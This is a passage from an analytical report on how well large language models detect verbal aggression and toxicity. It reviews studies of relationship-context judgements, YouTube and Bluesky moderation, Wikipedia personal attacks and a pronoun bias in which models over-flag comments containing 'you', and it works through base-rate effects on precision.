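Newer models have overreacted in a similar way on a different subject. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini on how people judge a speaker who tells an insurance agent or a friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". All three models matched the direction of every human effect, but Gemini's effects differed from the human ones by an average of 148% of the human effect's size. A prompt with a worked example of comparing alternative wordings raised this to 209%, while asking the model to consider what the speaker might know and want lowered it to 85%. Claude showed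 the same pattern with smaller errors, and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Asking models to consider what the speaker might know and want might also help with relationship histories, but this would need its own test.

### Overestimating how good the listener will feel

The models also predicted whether each turn would make the listener feel worse, the same or better. With excusing backstories, all three predicted more positive reactions than they should have. GPT-4o was 0.12 points too high on the three-point scale, and the other two were 0.08 too high. An error of 0.12 is equivalent to rating about one turn in eight a step too high and the rest correctly. With incriminating backstories, GPT-4o and LLaMA-4 were still slightly too high, but Gemini was 0.07 points too low. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models "consistently" overestimate how positively a message will make the listener feel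 is therefore a bit strong.

One possible reason is that the models judge a message's effect by the sender's motive. Mel's grief explains why she wants Lina at home, but Lina may still feel guilty or trapped. If a tool warns the sender only when it predicts that the partner will feel worse, overly positive predictions will make it miss hurtful messages in the relationships that appear healthiest.

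Models may also favour pleasant answers more generally. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that when several models agreed on the emotion in a line of dialogue, they chose a neutral or positive emotion more than 80% of the time, and mostly mistook rarer emotions such as fear and disgust for common ones. Some of this is expected because most everyday talk is neutral or friendly.

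The human labels are guesses too. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared what participants in customer service chats said they felt with what outside annotators thought they felt. For fear, relief and admiration, more than 70% of the cases appeared only in the participants' own reports. Lina is fictional, so the labels can't be checked against her own account of how she felt.

### Fictional families and outside raters

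In almost 88% of their answers, the raters agreed that the conversations and backstories were believable, but believable arguments may still be untypical. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared bullying chats written by language models with chats from teenagers' role-play. The models reproduced the broad structure, such as who dominates whom, but distorted how much aggression there was and how it developed. GPT-4o toned the harm down and Grok-2 exaggerated it. Shen and colleagues used an older GPT model and asked it for subtle conflict, so PersonaConflicts is little evidence of how a detector would cope with a couple's worst fights.

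The raters had also read only one paragraph about Mel, whereas a real Lina would remember years of living with her. As *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* explains, relationship researchers call it "sentiment override" when people's reports of a partner's specific behaviour follow their overall view of the relationship. A real history might therefore change how someone judges a single message by much more than 0.23 standard deviations.

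*Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from real recipients, 66 young people in China who labeled messages that adults had judged harmless. Among the messages they considered toxic, the participants rated those from family, partners and friends as riskier than those from strangers. The paper also reports that young people are more tolerant of people they know, but this is less certain because all the acceptable messages in that comparison came from public datasets and counted as messages from strangers. Telling five language models who had sent a message, along with details such as the reader's age and gender, raised their accuracy by 1 to 12 percentage points. Short facts like these may be easier for a model to use than a dramatic story, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

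Shen and colleagues published their results in November 2025, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. In *NICE* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, a group of models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.75 for agreement with experts' rankings, slightly above the 0.70 average for ordinary people. Newer models may well handle Mel's remark better too. But NICE doesn't test how well models detect aggression, and a model can predict what an expert would recommend and still overestimate how much a bad history changes the way one sentence comes across.

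Even a much better model would need someone to describe the relationship's history, and Mel and Lina would probably describe theirs very differently. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash short accounts of ambiguous situations, such as a friend who hasn't repaid a debt. In 63 of 72 replies, the models settled on one reading or gave advice that assumed one. They adopted the narrator's interpretation in 36% of replies to first-person accounts and 19% of replies to third-person accounts. The study is small and only one person coded the replies. Still, a tool that relied on one partner's description of the relationship could excuse that partner's messages and flag the other's.

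## One prompt, three models: insults in YouTube comments

People who comment on a stranger's video share much less history than a couple does, and many of their insults are blunt, so their hostility should be easier to detect. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three LLMs on 5,080 YouTube comments and, unlike the SpeakSoftly study, counted both false alarms and missed harmful comments. The models' seemingly good scores depend heavily on the choice of videos, where more than a quarter of the comments were harmful.

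### The comments and the prompt

The comments come from four videos, one each about gaming, lifestyle, food and music. Muminovic first collected 1,000 comments from each candidate video, kept only videos where more than 20% of these were abusive, and then drew a random sample. Two raters marked a comment as harmful if it contained bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults or death-related threats. After settling their disagreements, they had labelled 1,334 comments harmful and 3,746 harmless. Some comments are in Arabic or Indonesian, but the vast majority are in English, so the results are weak evidence about the other two languages.

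The raters initially agreed on 91% of the comments, and Muminovic reports a kappa of 0.83, but these figures are inconsistent. If both raters marked about 26% of comments as harmful, they would agree on 61% by chance, which makes kappa about 0.77, still good agreement for this kind of task.

Every model received the same short prompt, with instructions to decide whether the comment contains "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language", consider context, tone and potential impact, and answer 1 or 0. The prompt includes no definition, and "harmful language" is broader than what the raters were looking for. A model that flagged "you're a bit dim" would be following the prompt, but the flag would count as a false alarm if the raters hadn't considered the insult severe. The models also received each comment on its own, so they had no context to consider.

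### What the models got wrong

The table shows each model's scores and errors.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Harmless comments flagged | False-positive rate | Harmful comments missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.887 | 0.841 | 143 | 3.8% | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.767 | 0.875 | 354 | 9.5% | 167 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024-02-29) | 0.920 | 0.720 | 83 | 2.2% | 373 |

Claude missed more than a quarter of the harmful comments. Gemini missed one in eight but raised over four times as many false alarms as Claude. GPT-4.1 had the highest F1, at 0.863.

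Two people read 200 of the disagreements between models and raters to find out what misled the models. Muminovic describes the kinds of error they found but not how common each was. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the raters accepted as exaggerated criticism of a performance. Gemini often flagged concern, such as "please take care of yourself", and Claude tended to flag jokes and casual profanity. All three flagged "Y'all are so toxic" and "Omg...321lbs! That's so sad". The second is a debatable false alarm, since a creator could easily find it hurtful.

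Most of the missed comments were sarcasm or coded insults. Claude missed "Send this man back to Arkham", which calls a creator insane by referring to the asylum in the Batman stories. GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile". All three models missed a suggestion to ignore a creator "to make him fall off", which contains no insult but encourages others to join in. Muminovic lists mixed-language slang as another weakness, without giving an example.

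Claude flagged harmless sarcastic jokes as well as missing sarcastic attacks, so moving its threshold would not fix both problems.

### The same models in an ordinary chat

Suppose a company uses these models on a chat where 2% of messages are harmful, and that their recall and false-positive rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 messages, 200 are harmful and 9,800 are harmless:

| Model | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
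|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 168 | 374 | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 175 | 926 | 16% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 144 | 217 | 40% |

Even Claude, the most cautious of the three, is wrong in three flags out of five.

All three models look better on the benchmark than they would in the chat, because the benchmark has only 2.8 harmless comments for each harmful one, whereas the chat has 49. Each correct flag therefore comes with about 17 times as many false alarms in the chat. To keep its precision of 0.887 there, GPT-4.1 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2% instead of 3.8%. The order of the models stays the same, but the trade-off for Gemini's higher recall becomes much worse. In the chat, Gemini catches 7 more harmful messages than GPT-4.1 and raises 552 more false alarms.

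Muminovic recommends combining models, and this could work well because only 12 harmless comments were flagged by all three. A tool that required all three models to agree would therefore have a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Its recall would be between 44%, if no two models missed the same comment, and 72%, if the other two caught everything that Claude caught. In the chat, its precision would be 74% to 82%. The company would have far fewer false alarms but miss at least 56 of the 200 harmful messages.

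The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the false-positive rate stays the same in the chat. Harmless comments under a video full of abuse are probably harder to judge than a chat message like "see you at three", so the models may raise fewer false alarms in the chat than the table shows.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with the same policy on a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky and on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. About 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, compared with 83.7% of the moderated ones. GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31 on the random posts and 0.87 on the moderated ones, while Gemini 3.5 had 0.55 and 0.88.

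The harmless posts in the moderated set were much harder to classify than those in the random sample. The published figures imply that GPT-5.6 flagged roughly three quarters of the former and only about 4% of the latter. Its precision was still far higher on the moderated set because that set contained so few harmless posts. The figures for random posts are rough because they rest on about 27 harmful posts. Many of Bluesky's categories also concern sexual or graphic images rather than aggression. Still, the figures make it unlikely that precision in an ordinary chat would come close to the benchmark's, even if the messages were easier to classify.

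Research on hate speech suggests the same. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average precision of 40% on academic datasets but only 9.4% on random tweets. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds.

### Do newer models do better?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models in the YouTube benchmark with much stronger ones. The newer comparisons use different posts and definitions, so they don't show exactly how much has improved, but the next few generations of models clearly still raised false alarms.

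*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, using Bluesky's definition of a rude post. On posts where Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers all agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones and flagged 4% to 9% of the acceptable ones. (The abstract describes the opposite pattern for rudeness, but these figures are from the body of the paper.) Recall is much higher than in the YouTube benchmark, but the false-positive rate is no lower, even though leaving out disputed posts should have made the task easier. If 2% of posts were rude, precision would be about 18% to 33%. Some of those flags might be right under another definition, because Bluesky's covers crude language as well as disrespect.

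A later version of a model doesn't always catch more, either. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLMs on 766 Reddit posts, of which 14.6% were toxic. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were toxic. The later GPT-5.4-mini caught 79%, and 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic. These figures imply false-positive rates of about 17% and 5%, respectively. The later model agreed better with the human labels overall.

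False alarms are an even bigger problem when the target is rarer. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on tweets from a single day, 0.29% of which were hateful, and found that it achieved high recall only with very low precision. The older scoring models in the study most often raised false alarms on offensive tweets that didn't target a protected group. Some of those tweets presumably insulted an individual, so a detector of verbal aggression would have been right to flag them.

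### A trained model on Wikipedia comments

Chen and Yu (2025), in *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, compared twelve LLMs with their own graph neural network, which classifies each Wikipedia comment using both its text and the text of similar comments linked to it. To find these links, the model represents each comment's meaning as a list of numbers and connects comments with similar numbers. The links don't follow who replied to whom, so the model has no more access to the conversation than the LLMs do.

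The main metric is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen uncivil comment scores higher than a randomly chosen civil one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Task | Graph model, AUC | Best LLM, AUC | Graph model, F1 | Best LLM, F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal attacks | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.883 |
| Aggression | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.877 |
| Toxicity | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.910 | 0.898 |

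The graph model has a slightly higher AUC than the LLMs on every task. On personal attacks, the task closest to verbal aggression, four of the LLMs have a higher F1, so Chen and Yu's claim that their model "consistently" outperforms LLMs is too strong.

It is also doubtful that the graph explains the lead. Chen and Yu trained their model on thousands of comments labelled by the same crowdworkers whose judgements they used to score it. They don't describe the LLMs' prompts or mention training the LLMs on these labels. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, who collected the labels for personal attacks, had already reached an AUC of 0.966 in *Ex Machina* (2016) with a small neural network that only counted short strings of characters. The test sets differ, so this doesn't prove that the older model was better, but it suggests that learning what crowdworkers consider an attack matters more than the graph's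 links.

The precision figures need the same correction as those for YouTube. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found that 0.9% were attacks. To get enough examples for training, they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking people, and 16.9% of those comments were attacks. Chen and Yu count 13.5% attacks in the combined data and describe this as the real-world prevalence, although it is about 15 times the rate in the random sample. They then rebalanced the data so that about half the comments were uncivil.

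Their graph model's precision on personal attacks is 86.2%. Its precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 45% of the test comments were attacks and that the model flagged 11% or 12% of the acceptable ones. With those error rates, precision would fall to about 55% if 13.5% of comments were attacks, and to about 7% if 0.9% were, as in the random sample. The LLMs' precision would fall in the same way.

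A higher threshold can prevent many of these false alarms, but it also makes the classifier miss more attacks. Wulczyn and colleagues chose their threshold using random comments. Their classifier had a false-positive rate of only 0.34%, but with precision and recall both at 0.63, it missed more than a third of the attacks.

### Better model or different threshold?

Chen and Yu report AUC, which partly separates how well a model ranks comments from where it sets the threshold for flagging them. On personal attacks, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same AUC, 0.942 and 0.941. Qwen has higher recall (0.945 against 0.839), and Claude has higher precision (0.891 against 0.824). Most of that difference seems to come from the threshold. Amazon's Nova Lite has the highest precision of all the models, 0.927, but the lowest AUC, 0.800, so it is a worse classifier as well as a more cautious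 one. These comparisons are a little uncertain because Chen and Yu don't explain how they obtained scores from the LLMs.

The models in the YouTube benchmark returned only a 0 or a 1, so separating a model's threshold from its ability to tell harmful comments from harmless ones requires an assumption. Suppose each model flags a comment when a hidden score passes its threshold, and that scores for harmful and harmless comments follow two bell curves of equal width. If Gemini's threshold were raised to match Claude's false-positive rate, its recall would be about 67%, compared with Claude's 72%. On this assumption, Gemini's higher measured recall comes entirely from a lower threshold. GPT-4.1 would beat both, with a recall of about 78% at Claude's false-positive rate and 93% at Gemini's, so its lead probably reflects a better model.

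Neither study can separate a model's threshold from its definition of harmful. If Gemini classified mild insults as harmful and the raters didn't, the result would look like a low threshold. The two problems need different remedies. A written definition that excludes mild insults could remove those false alarms without missing any severe insults, whereas a higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms but also miss some severe insults. Muminovic used a single prompt and left the definition to the models, so the benchmark can't show which remedy Gemini needed.

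## False alarms on news comments that say “you”

Besides a low threshold or a vague definition, the word "you" can cause false alarms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested seven LLMs on comments from news sites, and all seven flagged harmless comments more often when the comments contained "you". This is a serious problem for a detector of verbal aggression, because people say "you" in questions, advice and most replies to another person, as well as in attacks.

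Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 prompted the study. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and is not directly helping users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Yue and Vance, citing Hartmann and colleagues, write that hundreds of studies relied on Perspective although nobody had validated it for that role. They expect researchers to use LLMs next, which would replace Perspective's errors with different ones.

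### How the study counted false alarms

The comments come from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions under news articles. Crowd raters read each comment on its own, without the comment it replied to, and chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Most comments had four raters. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "very toxic" or "toxic". By this rule, 7.6% of the 1.25 million comments are toxic.

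Two of the LLMs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are recent commercial models from Anthropic. The other five (Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, OLMo-2, Granite 3.1 and Llama 3.1) are older and small enough for researchers to run themselves. Haiku and Qwen labelled every comment, and the rest labelled the comments on a 5% sample of the articles, about 60,000 in all. All seven answered the same question as the raters, with the same definitions.

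Haiku called 22% of the comments toxic and Sonnet 27%, about three times as many as the crowd did. Haiku's recall was 65% and its false-positive rate 19%, so fewer than one in four of its flags were right.

A stricter threshold might have solved this, so Yue and Vance also compared the models "at the crowd's rate", with each model flagging about as many comments as the crowd calls toxic. They asked the two Claude models to rate each comment in the sample from 0 to 100 and flagged the highest-rated 7.5%, roughly 4,550 comments. For the other models, they used the probability that the model gave to the two toxic answers. Since the models flag the same number of comments, they differ only in which comments they flag. Precision also equals recall in this setup, and both are about 37% for Haiku.

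The table shows how often each labeler flagged comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. "Second-person words" are "you", "your" and their other forms. The single rater is drawn at random from each comment's raters and scored against the majority of the others. Detoxify is an older trained classifier that stands in for Perspective, and here it flags comments at the same rate as the crowd.

| Labeler | No second-person words | Four or more |
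|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |

People also flag comments with many "you"s more often, but the increase is about 4 percentage points for a single human rater and 39 for Haiku. The pattern appears within each of five bands of comment length, so longer comments don't fully explain it.

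Even when the seven LLMs flagged comments at the same rate as the crowd, each was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with at least four second-person words as one with none. A stricter threshold therefore gives a site fewer false alarms, but people who address someone directly still get far more than their share.

### Changing only the pronoun

Comments that say "you" might differ from other comments in many ways. They might contain more disagreement, for example, or more rudeness that the raters missed. To find out whether the word itself causes flags, Yue and Vance used paired edits:

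1. They selected 4,000 comments with second-person words. Of these, 1,500 were clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels deep in a thread, 1,500 were clearly non-toxic comments that started a thread, and 1,000 were toxic. "Clearly non-toxic" means that fewer than 20% of a comment's raters called it toxic.
2. A fixed rule replaced "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and so on, and left everything else alone.
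3. The models labelled the originals and the edited versions in one shuffled batch, without knowing which was which.
4. For the reverse test, Yue and Vance took a separate set of comments that contained "they" but no "you", and changed "they" to "you".

| Comments and edit | Flagged by Haiku, before → after | Flagged by Sonnet, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-toxic deep replies, "you" → "they" | 28.4% → 19.5% | 33.6% → 21.9% |
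| Non-toxic thread starters, "you" → "they" | 22.7% → 19.9% | 21.9% → 18.1% |
| Toxic comments, "you" → "they" | 74.0% → 65.1% | 78.8% → 70.2% |
| Non-toxic deep replies, "they" → "you" | 9.8% → 14.6% | 13.8% → 20.1% |
| Non-toxic thread starters, "they" → "you" | 17.0% → 22.1% | 17.6% → 23.6% |

Removing "you" always lowered the flag rate, and adding "you" always raised it. The effect grew with the number of edits, then levelled off. In the 5% sample, replacing one second-person word lowered Haiku's flag rate on non-toxic comments by 4.8 points, replacing two lowered it by 8.7, three by 13.0, and four or more by 12.0.

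In one pair, Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not "I recommend they also read this awesome article". The original seems inoffensive.

Replacing "you" by a mechanical rule sometimes produces bad English, such as "I bet them're wrong", which could affect a model's answer. Yue and Vance therefore had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once with "you" and once in the third person, keeping the meaning and level of politeness the same. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the deep replies paraphrased with "you" and 18.1% of those paraphrased in the third person. The difference was almost the same with the rule, so bad grammar does not explain it.

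A more serious weakness of the edits is that changing a pronoun can change how aggressive a sentence is. "They're liars" may be about politicians, but "You're liars" attacks the people reading it. Some of the extra flags in the reverse test could therefore be correct, but nobody rated the edited comments, so the number is unknown. The "awesome article" pair doesn't have this problem, because neither version attacks anyone.

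The pronoun also explains only a small part of Haiku's false alarms. When Yue and Vance rewrote every second-person comment in the 5% sample, Haiku's false-positive rate fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, so about five in six of its false alarms would have happened anyway. Recall also fell, from 65.0% to 60.7%, so a site that rewrote pronouns before running the classifier would raise its precision only from about 22% to 24%.

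### A false rise in toxicity

Even a modest bias can produce a false finding if it affects some parts of a conversation more than others. Researchers have long suspected that replies become more toxic deeper in a thread. Yue and Vance measured this with the slope of toxicity on reply depth. A comment that starts a thread has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, and so on.

With each level of replies, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points under the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points under Haiku's labels for the same comments. By the fifth level, this is a fall of about half a point under the crowd's labels and a rise of almost 5 points under Haiku's.

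Deep replies are more likely to address someone, so a model that wrongly flags "you" will wrongly flag more comments at deeper levels. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down.

Yue and Vance give a simple example of how a small rise in false alarms can look like rising toxicity. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every depth and a classifier catches 80% of them. It also flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at depth 0, 6% at depth 1, and so on up to 11% at depth 6. At depth 0 it flags 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5% of all comments, and at depth 6 it flags 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 11% = 17.9%. The flagged share rises by 0.9 percentage points per level, even though the share of toxic comments stays the same.

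For real data, they split the difference between the two slopes into three parts:

model's slope − crowd's slope = (recall − false-positive rate − 1) × crowd's slope + false-positive term + true-positive term

The first part is the effect of errors that are equally common at every depth. These errors only pull a slope towards zero, provided that recall is higher than the false-positive rate. The false-positive term is positive if false alarms become more common with depth, and the true-positive term is positive if recall rises with depth. For Haiku the three parts are +0.06, +0.94 and +0.04, which add up to about 1.05. So roughly 90% of the error comes from false alarms becoming more common deeper in the thread.

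Two checks link these false alarms to "you". When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's slope no longer differed significantly from the crowd's. When they rewrote the pronouns in the 5% sample, the difference shrank by 67%, and it disappeared when they compared comments only with others in the same thread.

The edit is the stronger evidence about the word itself, because comparing comments with equal numbers of "you"s also controls for whatever tends to accompany the word. Addressing someone probably explains nearly all of the false rise, and the pronoun alone probably explains about two thirds.

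Larger samples don't correct this kind of error, and they make the wrong answer look more certain. Haiku's result for whether toxicity rises, falls or stays flat differed from the crowd's in 70% of random samples of 10,000 comments and in all samples of 100,000.

These are the results for all seven models at the crowd's rate, on the 5% sample:

| Model | Kappa with the crowd | Flag rate with four or more second-person words, relative to none | Model's slope minus the crowd's |
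|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | 4.3 times | +0.49 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | 5.1 times | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.30 | 5.0 times | +0.26 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.24 | 4.0 times | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.21 | 3.3 times | +0.19 |
| Granite 3.1 | 0.30 | 3.3 times | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.26 | 3.6 times | −0.07 (not significant) |

The two models that agree best with the crowd have the largest false rise. Yue and Vance prove that even a very high kappa would barely constrain the slope.

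Detoxify had almost no false rise, so the older findings made with Perspective may not have this problem. If a news site replaced Perspective with an LLM, its long discussions could suddenly appear nastier. Similarly, an employer comparing departments could wrongly conclude that a team whose members write directly to each other is more aggressive than an equally polite team that mostly writes about clients.

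### Did the raters miss real rudeness?

The models might be right. Replies deep in a thread may be ruder in ways that four low-paid crowd workers reading isolated comments don't notice.

Yue and Vance first looked at the 73% of non-toxic comments for which no rater chose a toxic answer or marked an insult, a threat or any other subtype of toxicity. Haiku still flagged 8.3% of those with no second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more. Among the comments in this group that the platform's moderators had approved, its false alarms also became more common as depth increased.

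They then used labels from an earlier project in which five new raters saw 9,903 of the replies together with the comment being answered, so the raters knew whom each "you" addressed. The new raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters on the same replies. The share they called toxic also fell slightly with depth. Haiku, also given the earlier comment, flagged 30.4%. Even if it caught every reply the new raters called toxic, they would agree with fewer than 4% of its flags.

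There are some signs of real escalation. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, the share that moderators rejected rises by 0.25 points per level, and the share with at least one vote for an attack on someone's identity rises by 0.12 points. But Haiku's false alarms rise by about 1 point per level, so these signs could explain at most a quarter of that rise.

This evidence rules out missed rudeness as the explanation for the false rise, but it doesn't show that all these flags are mistakes. Yue and Vance print twelve short comments that no rater called toxic but Haiku flagged until the pronoun changed. One is "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", an obvious insult that would count as verbal aggression under almost any definition. In another, the commenter tells the reader that they have "absolutely no idea" what they are talking about. Yue and Vance describe most of the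 twelve as curt or rude.

The crowd was evidently quite tolerant, which is easy to be when toxicity is defined by whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion. If the reference labels were for verbal aggression instead, Haiku's false-positive rate on "you" would probably be somewhat lower. But the lead paint comment also shows a problem with Haiku, which did not flag the version with "they", though it is just as insulting. Haiku had caught the attack partly because of the word "you", which also appears in the comment recommending an awesome article.

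### Remedies that failed

To reduce these false alarms, Yue and Vance added an instruction to Haiku's prompt saying that addressing someone directly "is not by itself toxic" and that the model should judge what the comment says to or about the person. They also tried giving it examples with the crowd's labels, and extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. In another version, they removed the word "you" from the instructions in case the model was treating the comments as addressed to it.

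| Version of the prompt | Comments flagged | Haiku's slope minus the crowd's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 22.2% | +1.24 |
| Without "you" in the instructions | 22.6% | +1.31 |
| Told that address is not toxic | 20.4% | +1.50 |
| Eight examples | 22.8% | +1.53 |
| Sixteen examples | 26.3% | +1.58 |
| Extended thinking | 24.0% | +2.07 |

None of these changes reduced the false rise, and all but the reworded instructions made it significantly worse. The version with eight examples had the highest kappa of the four candidate prompts that Yue and Vance compared, so a developer who chose between them by agreement with human labels would have picked it over the original, even though the original has a smaller false rise.

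The slope doesn't measure the number of false alarms, though. Haiku flagged fewer comments when told that address is not toxic, so the instruction may have prevented some false alarms, but not enough of those deep in the threads. A slightly different wording also seems to have helped Sonnet a little, lowering its excess slope from 1.42 to 1.30. Such an instruction might still be worth including for a developer who only wants fewer false alarms, but it is unlikely to remove the bias.

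Showing the model the comment being answered didn't help either. Haiku flagged 30.9% of the replies when it saw that comment and 22.4% when it didn't, and its excess slope among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59. Sonnet's slope hardly changed. The earlier comment seemed likely to help because it makes clear that "you" is just part of a reply, and in the PersonaConflicts study the models agreed better with people once they had seen the conversation.

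Rewriting the pronouns also helped less when the models could see both comments. Among replies where either comment addressed someone, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed 25% of Haiku's false rise and 48% of Sonnet's. The models must have been reacting to something besides the pronoun.

Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 and flagging the same share of comments as the crowd did helped most, cutting the false rise to about a third of its original size for both Claude models. For Sonnet, the improvement came from the stricter threshold. For Haiku, most of the improvement came from the new question, which used a numerical scale and Perspective's definition of toxicity, because the false rise stayed small even when Yue and Vance lowered the threshold until Haiku flagged 20% of comments again. When they set an extreme threshold by counting only the answer "very toxic", Haiku's slope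 was flat, but it caught only 6% of the toxic comments, which made it useless as a classifier.

### Where the bias is weaker

Yue and Vance repeated the test on other collections of messages, where human raters had looked for more specific things than toxicity. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, Haiku flagged acceptable messages with a second-person word than those without one. The first column gives results for the general question about toxicity, and the second for the question that each collection's raters had answered.

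| Messages and what the raters looked for | Asked about toxicity | Asked the raters' question |
|---|---:|---:|
| News comments, toxicity | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Reddit, abuse | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Reddit, hate speech | 23.7 | 2.9 |
| Gab, hate speech | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Wikipedia talk pages, personal attacks | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| Conversations with chatbots, unsafe messages | −0.2 | not comparable |

Some flags in the first column are correct, because an insult can be toxic without being hate speech. The second column is the fairer test, and it shows a smaller bias.

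The Wikipedia result is the most relevant to verbal aggression because its prompt comes close to separating attacks on a person from attacks on a position. It defines personal attacks as insulting, belittling, threatening or harassing remarks aimed at a person, and excludes disagreement, criticism of edits or arguments, and firm but civil language. Haiku still flagged acceptable comments with "you" 7.8 points more often than other acceptable comments. A precise definition seems to help, but the narrower question also made Haiku flag fewer comments of every kind, which alone would shrink the gap.

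In the conversations with chatbots, messages with a second-person word were not flagged more often overall, though messages with three or more were still flagged more often than messages with none. At every point in these conversations, 56% to 75% of the safe messages address the other party, so "you" may look normal there. If so, the bias could also be weak in private chats between partners or colleagues, where most messages address someone. But people talk differently to a chatbot than to a spouse, and Yue and Vance had no private conversations between people to test.

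They also tested only English text and no commercial models except Claude. GPT and Gemini models may have the same bias, since five open models from five developers do, but its size varies so much between models that a developer would have to measure it.

### Topics and groups

Mentioning a sensitive group or topic can also trigger a false alarm. An earlier paper, *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), tested three models on implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without hateful words. LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b often flagged harmless statements that mentioned such groups or topics, such as the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime against black women but expresses no hatred of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more balanced and, if anything, missed slightly too much hate speech.

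Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to statements that combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic, because the two models didn't over-flag in a third dataset whose harmless statements lacked that combination. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't edit the statements to see whether the flags disappeared.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, first considered the simpler explanation that models react to offensive words. They gave GPT-4o comments that human raters had judged harmless and asked whether each was toxic.

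| Dataset | False alarms, comments with offensive words | False alarms, comments without |
|---|---:|---:|
| IsHate | 3,122 of 4,264 (73%) | 1,080 of 13,605 (8%) |
| SBIC | 2,315 of 6,462 (36%) | 1,686 of 23,457 (7%) |
| Civil Comments | 674 of 1,381 (49%) | 1,589 of 28,619 (6%) |

Harmless comments were 5 to 9 times as likely to cause a false alarm if they contained offensive words. But few harmless comments do, so 70% of the false alarms on Civil Comments came from comments without any. Filtering out swear words, or telling the model to ignore them, would leave most of these false alarms.

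To look for other possible causes, Wang and colleagues examined short comments without offensive words that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-3.1 8B had wrongly flagged. They asked the model that had flagged each comment to imagine who had probably written it and in what situation. Then they measured whether the imagined scene was closer in meaning to a given topic than the comment was, and compared the result with that for comments the model had correctly passed.

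Debate, conspiracy and politics stood out in the scenes for wrongly flagged comments. Race hardly did, which contrasts with the headline about black women, although the models and method were different.

The scene a model imagines doesn't establish why it flagged a comment, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo imagined someone in a heated online debate. That is a reasonable guess from the tone, which could explain the flag by itself. But the comment also contains "you", as do several others that the researchers quote, including "Can you read?" and "Yes you are." Since Wang and colleagues didn't control for pronouns, some of the apparent association with debate may be the bias that Yue and Vance found.

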